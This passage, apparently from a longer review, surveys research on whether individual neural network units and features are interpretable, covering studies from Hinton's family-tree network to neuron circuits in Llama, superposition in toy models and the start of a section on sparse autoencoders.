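Smolensky expected single units to have finer meanings than words, and Lloyd warned that some might have no meaning we could state. Researchers have studied the question since the 1980s, but their results are hard to compare because they used different standards for calling a unit interpretable. Some looked for a common theme in the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Others measured how selective the unit is, predicted its activation on new inputs, or removed it and checked what the network could no longer do.

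### Units in small networks

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986), Hinton trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each containing 12 people. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to name the other person. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input showed that Colin was English or which generation he belonged to. The input units for people connected to a layer of only six hidden units.

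After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network could also complete the other four. Hinton read the meanings of several hidden units from their incoming weights. One distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. These properties are useful because they apply to many facts. Colin's aunt, for example, must have his nationality and belong to the generation above him.

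This network fits Smolensky's hypothesis (8b) well. It represents each person as a pattern over six units, and each unit helps represent many people. The units' meanings are finer-grained than a concept like "Colin", although "Italian" and "generation" are themselves ordinary concepts.

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) examined a network that classified 576 logical arguments by type and validity. For each hidden unit, they plotted the unit's activation for every argument as a dot. The dots often fell into a few separate, narrow bands, and the arguments in a band shared definite properties, such as containing the connective "or". This is a stricter test than looking only at the examples that activate a unit most, because it also covers weak and intermediate activations. However, the bands may partly result from the units' unusual bell-shaped activation function, which peaks at one input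 sum and falls off on either side.

Bowers and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to recall words. When the network had to hold several words in memory at once using the same units, it developed units that responded to single letters or words, and the number of these selective units grew with the number of words it had to hold. Training on one word at a time did not create this pressure to develop selective units. The pressure comes from the ambiguity described earlier for the distributed code for drinks, which arises only when several patterns are active together. So whether a network's code is local or distributed can depend on its task as well as its architecture.

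### Why a network can have preferred axes

A single unit is one axis of activation space. There is no reason to expect this axis to be more meaningful than any other direction unless the network processes it differently, as it does when it applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

Suppose a layer of two units replaces negative values with zero, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which the layer leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The layer therefore computes something different when we rotate its axes. Without the nonlinear function, both routes would give (1, −1), and the choice of axes would make no difference.

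Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. Neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers have one, while the residual stream mostly does not. Common training methods may still favour the stream's axes slightly, because they scale the correction to each weight separately. But a privileged axis need not be meaningful to people, because a unit applies its nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs, and that sum can mix things that seem unrelated.

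*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most activated a single unit in an image network with those that lay furthest along a random direction in the same layer. The two sets looked about equally coherent, so the paper concluded that meaning belongs to the layer's activation space as a whole rather than to single units.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested units against a fixed list of over a thousand concepts instead of asking people to find a theme. It used images labelled to show where each concept appeared. A unit counted as a detector for "lamp", for example, if the regions that activated it most overlapped enough with the labelled lamps. The researchers then applied random rotations to the 256 units in one layer of a network that recognized scenes. A full rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with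 detectors by about 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

The rotation test is better evidence, because people can find something in common among almost any small set of images. It showed that training had aligned some concepts with the units. But the standard for a detector was lenient. The overlap had to be only 4% of the two regions' combined area, so a unit could count as a lamp detector while responding to much besides lamps.

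### Selective units and units with several meanings

Morcos and colleagues (2018) tested whether selective units are more important to an image network than unselective ones. To measure a unit's selectivity, they took its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for all other classes, then divided the difference by the sum. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. When they removed units, they found little relation between selectivity and the loss in overall accuracy.

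Overall accuracy can hide a unit's effect on particular classes. If removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes by 50 percentage points and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Zhou and colleagues (2018) measured each class separately and found that removing one unit could seriously impair accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

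Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without using sentiment labels. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit at a high or low value also made the network write positive or negative reviews.

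In 2021, Goh and colleagues described multimodal neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. These inputs look very different, so the neuron's meaning is closer to an ordinary concept than to a visual feature. Such broad meanings can also cause errors. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

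Other units had no obvious single meaning. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Hinton was already discussing why training might produce them in the early 1980s, according to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. The same post reports that Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. The leading explanation, covered in the next section, is that networks store more features than they have units.

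In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested how few neurons a probe needs to detect a property of the text by limiting each probe to a small number of neurons and varying that number. In early layers, many properties required combinations of polysemantic neurons. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to a single broad property, such as whether the text was in French.

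Also in 2023, researchers at OpenAI tried to explain all of the more than 300,000 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The researchers scored each explanation by how well the predictions correlated with the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), by Nick Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure.

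A neuron may score low because it has no simple meaning, or because GPT-4 failed to find or apply the meaning it has. By the end of 2023, most researchers had moved from neurons to learned dictionaries of directions, which a later section compares with neurons.

### Small groups of neurons in language models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) open *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by citing Smolensky for the view that concepts need not align with single neurons. They argue that researchers had dismissed neurons too quickly, partly because many comparisons used the output of a feed-forward layer rather than the activations of its neurons. That output is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream, and it has no privileged axes. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations instead.

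Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the top contributors, and set all the other neurons to their average activations. The circuits they found this way were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the numbers in the layer outputs. With a better method of estimating contributions, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and replacing just those neurons with their averages almost eliminated it. (A neuron that matters at two words counts twice.)

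Researchers traced 257 neurons that were important when a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that a single neuron can have a conceptual role, but a person chose the 23 neurons from a much larger circuit.

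In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without choosing a task first. They recorded which neurons contributed most to the same model's next-token predictions on ten million prompts, and grouped neurons that were often important on the same prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes words that begin with a vowel sound more likely after "an". With this group removed, the model completed "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential".

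They measured such changes by KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of predictions are identical and rises the more they differ. The table shows averages over 100 prompts ending in "an" on which the group was known to matter. The researchers switched off all the other neurons in the six layers except four that rank among the most important in their layers on more than 20% of prompts of all kinds.

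| Neurons of the group left on | Change in prediction (KL divergence) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| The strongest and one other, in layer 5 | 0.07 |
| Any five of the six | 0.06–0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Several of these neurons do nearly the same job, and the rest compensate when one is missing, so a researcher who removed only one would wrongly conclude that it did nothing. Other groups lack this redundancy. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

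These groups partly explained 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for randomly shuffled groups. A prompt counted as partly explained if a group accounted for the contribution of a single feed-forward layer, with attention and all the other layers intact. The largest class of groups, 42.3%, dealt with common phrases, while only 3.7% dealt with retrieving information or computing something. The unexplained prompts may depend on larger patterns, or the search may have missed the relevant groups.

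### Whether most neurons have one main job

In many current models, a feed-forward neuron computes two weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies it by the other. Its activation can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, and researchers often describe these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

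The disagreement with earlier work is partly about what counts as a single function. Cammarata argues that many apparently unrelated responses develop from each other during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This history explains why the responses share a neuron, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself". *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats polysemantic neurons, which respond to several concepts, as widespread and reports that methods that produce an explanation in a single pass do poorly on them.

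*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of what they do. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with predictions based on the description, they undid 73% of the repairable damage.

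The second result is more informative. Random text is easy to rule out, so the description "American places" might do nearly as well on the first test as "Colorado". A description must be more specific to predict how strongly a neuron activates on each token, and to do so well enough that the predictions can replace its actual activations.

Another approach is to examine what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which concepts a vector inside the model represents. The lens averages how small changes at one position affect the model's later processing (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

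One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B added "John" for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So a neuron whose inputs look polysemantic may have a simple output, although "John" here is a name rather than a particular person.

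*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream changed the model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods.

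### Weak activations and other pitfalls

A neuron's strongest activations are the easiest to explain, but they can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on each of 100 passages about coffee and 0.5 on each of 1,000 passages about tea. The 20 strongest examples would all be about coffee, yet tea would account for 500 of the 600 units of total activation. The choice of text can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that a neuron's strongest examples could suggest one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another.

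Tigges and colleagues answer that weak activations have little effect. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This supports focusing on strong activations, but a small average rise can hide large errors on rare inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point about the choice of prompts, since one purpose of studying a model's internals is to anticipate its behavior in unexpected situations.

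inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models. A larger model may thus have more selective neurons and still be harder to explain, because a full account of a single prediction involves more of them.

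In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron can look selective because its expert receives only certain kinds of token. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of by expert, neurons looked almost as selective within the clusters. This test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, in which the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

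A unit can also be selective for a concept without affecting the output, as in the earlier example of the unit that detects hot drinks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two tests for interpreting directions in a language model: the concept should be present when the direction is active, and changing the activation should affect behaviour accordingly. The same tests make sense for neurons, though the second may require changing several neurons together, as the "an" group shows.

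Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good explanation should therefore do better on the trained network than on an untrained one, just as the groups in Llama did better than shuffled groups.

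### Training networks to have readable units

Researchers can also change the training to make units easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream.

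This constraint also gives the residual stream preferred axes. If a neuron reads only the first of two numbers, its weights are (1, 0). After a rotation of 45 degrees, it would need two weights of about 0.71, which uses twice as many of the permitted connections. The constraint therefore favors keeping each property on as few axes as possible, a pressure that is absent in an ordinary transformer.

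Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it, replacing everything else with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value forward, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double. We can explain every step in ordinary concepts by referring only to individual units and weights.

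A circuit for nested lists provides a stronger test because researchers used it to predict a mistake. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. More text should therefore dilute the signal, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, all of which looked simple, and each took about a day. Some units had exactly one meaning across all the training data, but others did not. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a post about the work, they call it unlikely that anyone will train leading models this way, because of the cost. They hope instead to build a fully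 interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. In the networks of Ramsey and colleagues, by contrast, every weight helped to store many propositions.

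### How Smolensky's claims fare

Smolensky's first claim, that no single unit has the meaning of a word, does not hold for all networks. The Spider-Man neuron and the neuron for opening quotation marks are counterexamples, and the "say a capital" neuron is close to one. Such units are symbols by Chalmers's test.

However, Smolensky was right that many units have finer meanings than words. The neurons that favour a vowel sound after "an", like the phonetic features in the past-tense network, represent a distinction that speakers use without thinking about it. Shilov and colleagues describe work by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama that help to add numbers and are also used for hours, weekdays and months. These neurons belong to groups that track cycles of different lengths, and people rarely think of such cycles when they add.

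The second claim, that concepts are patterns over many units and each unit belongs to many patterns, also has good support. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This resembles Hinton's family trees, where different units contribute different properties of the same person. The "an" group is distributed in a weaker sense, since its neurons mostly duplicate each other, which makes it more like a local code than the patterns Smolensky had in mind.

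Evidence about single neurons bears less directly on (8c), the claim that exact accounts are tractable only at the level of units. The circuit for closing strings can be described almost completely in ordinary concepts, but it covers one simple task in a model trained to be readable. For ordinary models, short descriptions of neurons are useful approximations, as Smolensky would have expected. Even if every description were perfect, an account of one prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model would still have to combine about 286,000 descriptions, unless someone found larger units that summarize what the neurons do together.

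## Superposition, or storing more features than there are units

Many individual units respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is that a network represents each of these things as a direction across many units, and uses more directions than it has units. Each unit then contributes to many directions, so it appears to respond to a mixture of things.

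### Features as directions

This explanation depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) divides into two claims. The first is that activations break down into features, each of which we can understand without knowing the values of the others. The second is that each feature has its own direction in activation space. The activation vector is then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how active that feature is.

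Suppose the direction for "hot" is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "bitter" is (0.8, −0.6). A drink that is fully hot and half bitter is represented by (0.6, 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1, 0.5). Neither unit stands for heat or bitterness, but the dot product of this vector with the "hot" direction is 1, and with the "bitter" direction 0.5.

Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. A feature such as "this text is sarcastic" can be a very complicated function of the words.

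Elhage and colleagues expected networks to work this way because a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, which can read a direction. They also cited earlier work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". They found it harder to define a feature. Defining it as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while requiring that people understand it would exclude features a network might discover before people do. They settled on a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

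### Why there is room for so many directions

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If we allow small overlaps, the number can be exponentially larger. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a standard proof that uses random vectors. Each coordinate is +1/√d or −1/√d, with equal probability. The dot product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs, which mostly cancel. The probability that its absolute value exceeds μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).

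The larger gpt-oss model has a residual stream of 2,880 dimensions. By this formula, it has room for about three trillion directions, no two of which overlap by more than 0.2. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions. But if the maximum overlap is 0.1, the formula guarantees only about 1,300 directions, fewer than the 2,880 that fit with no overlap at all.

Small overlaps matter because they add up. If k features are active and each overlaps by μ with the direction we are reading, the result can be wrong by k times μ. To keep the error fixed, μ has to shrink as k grows, so the number of dimensions needed grows with k². Garg and colleagues proved that about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features so that a weighted sum can read any of them, and that nearly this many are necessary. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to the unit that reads the feature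 does not reduce this number much.

About k log(m/k) dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its components are zero. A layer can therefore represent a feature linearly even though no single unit in the next layer can read it accurately.

A network can also read a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. Two features can then have similar directions without interfering, as long as each is nearly perpendicular to the direction used to read the other. In the earlier example, reading along the vector (1, −0.75) recovered one filler exactly even though the two roles overlapped.

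### The toy model

These results show that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a small network and artificial data. Each input is a list x of n features. A feature is zero with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. It then tries to reconstruct the list:

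x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of biases. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two of these directions. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

Without the ReLU, the best the network can do is to keep the m most important features and drop the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same if the features are usually active, but represents more of them as they become rarer. With five features and two dimensions, the network went through three arrangements:

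- When features were always active, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the others.
- At 80% sparsity, it kept four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Opposite pairs work because the ReLU turns negative inputs into zero. When one feature in the pair is active, the output for the other receives a negative input and so is zero. The network makes a mistake only when both are active.

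### Five features in two dimensions

If five directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72°, or 0.309. Directions that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809. Suppose every bias is −0.309 and feature 1 is fully active. Its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. The two neighbouring features get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two get a negative number, which becomes 0.

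| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, the overlap cancels the bias and the output is exactly right. But if features 1 and 3 are active, the network outputs neither of them and instead outputs feature 2, which is absent. Better decoding could not fix this, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2. The hidden numbers are therefore exactly the same as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.618.

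The pentagon is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. The next table gives the average squared error, summed over the five features, for the pentagon and the two other arrangements. The features are equally important, and each is either 0 or 1. The output for a dropped feature is always that feature's average value.

| Chance that each feature is active | Two kept, three dropped | Two opposite pairs, one dropped | Pentagon |
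|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.47 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 2% | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.013 |

The best arrangement changes in the same order as in the trained networks. If each feature has a 50% chance of being active, only 16% of the inputs with any active features have exactly one. At a 10% chance, the share is 80%.

In the trained pentagons, the directions were longer than 1. With a length of 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a fully active feature would produce an output of 1. But a half-active feature would produce 0.28 instead of 0.5, so the bias has to be a compromise, and the trained networks used only a slightly negative one.

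Elhage and colleagues also varied which features occurred together. Features that tended to be active together got perpendicular directions where there was room, while features that never occurred together got opposite ones. In larger models the directions formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. The researchers thought superposition was likely to occur in real networks, but were much less sure that this geometry would.

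Later work on the same model suggests that their caution was justified. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained it with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. When the hidden layer was narrow, the network represented some features and ignored the rest, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the layer became wider, the set of represented features grew smoothly until it included all of them. In Elhage and colleagues' small models, by contrast, the best arrangement could change abruptly.

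The width needed to fit every feature grows roughly as E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. It therefore depends much more on E than on n. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first. If language models behave similarly, a concept that is rare in the training text should be missing from a small model and present in a larger one.

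### Composition and superposition

Connectionists in the 1980s already had codes in which each unit took part in many patterns. In *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, Chris Olah (2023) argues that the term "distributed representation" covers two different strategies. He illustrates them with an example from Thorpe (1989), in which a network must represent 16 items, four shapes in each of four colours.

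| Code | Units needed | What represents a red circle |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One unit for red circles |
| Compositional | 8 | A unit for red and a unit for circles |
| Dense | 4 | One of the 16 possible on/off patterns |

In the compositional code, whatever a later unit learns about red applies to red things of every shape. The dense code uses the fewest units but loses this benefit, because generally no weighted sum of its units picks out everything red. It also cannot represent two items at once.

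Both strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns, so there is a tradeoff between them. A group of m on/off units has 2^m possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, the units can represent only m features. If only one item occurs at a time, they can represent 2^m items. Most real cases are in between. An object rarely has two colours, for example, so a network can use overlapping patterns for different colours, and likewise for different shapes, and still combine any colour with any shape.

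The distributed code for drinks in the first section is purely compositional, since it has four units for four features. Coffee and cocoa overlap because both are hot, which lets the network generalize sensibly to cocoa after training on coffee. In superposition, unrelated features overlap because there are more features than units, and the overlap causes errors. Both kinds of overlap make units respond to several things, but only the first reflects which things the network treats as similar.

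Olah also notes a problem for probing. A linear probe can detect red in the local code by adding up the four units for red items, although the code has no feature for red.

Both strategies fit Smolensky's claim that each unit takes part in many patterns. But the superposition hypothesis adds that the features are separately meaningful and that each keeps the same direction in every context. In Smolensky's coffee example, the patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a can were mostly different. The hypothesis and the example are compatible if the features with constant directions are more specific than the concepts that words name. "Burnt odour" would then have the same direction in every scene, while "coffee" would be a group of such features that changes with the context. If "coffee" also had a constant direction, Smolensky's example would be wrong about that network.

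The formula for converting activations into amounts of each concept also fails under superposition, because it uses the inverse of a matrix of concept patterns, and no inverse exists when there are more patterns than units. In the pentagon, the same two activations can come from feature 2 alone or from features 1 and 3 together. To describe such a network in terms of its features, we need an extra assumption about which combinations of features are likely.

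### Computing with overlapping features

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition without first separating them. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute value of each of 100 inputs. The absolute value of x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the simple method takes two neurons per input and would cover only 20 inputs. When inputs were usually nonzero, each neuron processed one input. As nonzero inputs became rarer, more neurons processed several inputs, and eventually all of them did.

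In one arrangement, a neuron reads one input with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −½. It writes to the first output with a weight of ½ and to the second with a weight of 2. When the first input is 1, the neuron correctly adds 1 to the first output but wrongly adds 4 to the second. When the second input is −1, it correctly adds 1 to the second output and wrongly adds only ¼ to the first. Nearly all of the interference therefore falls on the second output, and another neuron cancels it by pushing that output below zero whenever the first input is positive.

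A better-known example of this kind now looks doubtful. In 2025, Braun and colleagues described a network that seemed to compute ReLU for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average error of 0.083, and their network had a lower error.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to a side effect of the network's design. The inputs also bypass the neurons through a residual stream, which mixes them slightly, so the neurons have to fit ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where the matrix M describes the mixing. When the researchers removed M, the network no longer beat 0.083 on rarely active inputs. Random mixing restored the advantage, and stronger mixing increased it up to a point. A network trained with mixing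 lost its advantage as soon as training continued without M.

This is strong evidence that fitting M improved the network's performance, although Bhagat and colleagues could not fully explain how. Their result does not affect the absolute-value network, which has no bypass. But that network solves an artificial task, and its designers left open how much useful computation superposition allows in general. They also noted that we cannot measure the benefit of superposition by comparing errors at different levels of sparsity, because making the inputs rarer changes the task.

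### Networks that store the same features differently

Two networks can learn the same features but give them different directions. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculated how this affects methods such as Laakso and Cottrell's, which measure the similarity of two networks by whether they place the same inputs close together. If both networks store the same n features in m units, with unrelated random directions, the expected similarity is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. For 1,000 features in 100 units, it is about 0.09, even though both networks represent the same features.

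In simulations, two networks that shared only some of their features could score higher for similarity than two networks that shared all of them but had fewer units. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that networks represent different things, which is another reason for caution about distances in activation space.

Liu and colleagues then compared pairs of image models. For most pairs and layers, features extracted from one model predicted the other's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. We would expect this under superposition, but the test favoured the extracted features because the researchers had trained the extraction method partly to make this prediction. The calculation also assumes that features are statistically independent and that the two networks' directions are unrelated. Networks of the same design may choose similar directions, which would make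 the similarity higher.

### Whether there is one correct set of directions

Any vector can be written as a sum of directions in infinitely many ways. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, a network's features are more than one convenient description among many. Suppose that a set of directions describes every activation vector exactly, using at most K features at a time, and that every combination of K features occurs. Then any smaller set that also describes every vector must use at least 2K features for some vectors.

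They explain this with the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort on most days. But to describe a tree on its own, this person would need another word, "nosidewalk", and have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for trees and sidewalks save more effort in the long run.

If the theory is right, many of the features found with a small set of directions should reappear in every larger set. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that convert text into vectors, using sparse autoencoders, which the next section describes. About 70% of the features in sets of about 4,000 had a match in every larger set, up to about 131,000. Sets extracted from different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. This is more than we would expect if the directions were arbitrary, though a substantial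 minority of features did not persist in the larger sets.

### Features that need more than one direction

The theorem assumes that every combination of features occurs. A date cannot be both a Monday and a Thursday, so we cannot use the theorem to predict whether the days of the week will be represented as seven directions or in some other arrangement.

A circle would be useful for adding days of the week. Suppose a network places the seven days at equal angles, about 51.4 degrees apart, starting with Monday at 0. Friday is then at 205.7 degrees, and adding three days means turning another 154.3 degrees, which leads to 360 degrees, or Monday again. The same turn adds three days to any day, whereas a network with seven unrelated directions would have to learn each case separately. No single direction can replace the circle. The direction that points to Monday, for example, gives the same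 value for Tuesday and Sunday, because they are equally far from it.

Researchers first found such circles in small networks trained only on this kind of arithmetic. The networks used them in what became known as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open language model. In the same study, altering the part of the activations that contained the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed their answers to questions about dates accordingly, so these two models were using it. GPT-2 could not do the date arithmetic, so this test does not show whether it used its circles. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama in 2026 help with both addition and weekdays, which suggests that models reuse such cycles for several tasks.

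Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as its features. A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that a circle lies in a plane, so each weekday is still a combination of two directions and the representation is still linear. But neither direction has a meaning of its own, so the first half of the hypothesis, that we can understand each feature independently, applies only to the pair. Counting directions would then overstate the number of meaningful features.

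Some directions may not refer to anything in the input. *Relational Composition* (2024) discusses networks that bind items by giving them matching "ID" vectors. Such a vector might show that a colour belongs with an object, but by itself it would stand for neither. Tensor products raise a related difficulty because, if the roles are perpendicular, "cats" as subject and "cats" as object have perpendicular vectors, so there is no single direction for "cats" that we could look for in every sentence.

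A network could also pack information nonlinearly. It could store two numbers between 0 and 1 in a single activation by using the first decimal place for one and the remaining places for the other. To store 0.37 and 0.52, it would keep the 3 from the first number and put 52 after it, giving 0.352. Elhage and colleagues thought that networks rarely do this, because a network would have to unpack the numbers before computing with them, and the sharp jumps involved are hard to learn. They based this on general reasoning about training rather than a search of real models.

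## Whether sparse dictionary features restore a symbolic level

If a language model represents "coffee" by the same direction in every context, that direction could play the same role as the symbol COFFEE in the caffeine program. There would then be a symbolic level above the single units, even if Smolensky is right about most of them. Researchers have searched for such directions mainly with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on the activations of a larger one.

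### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder receives an activation vector x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its first half, the encoder, calculates one number for each of a large set of dictionary features:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

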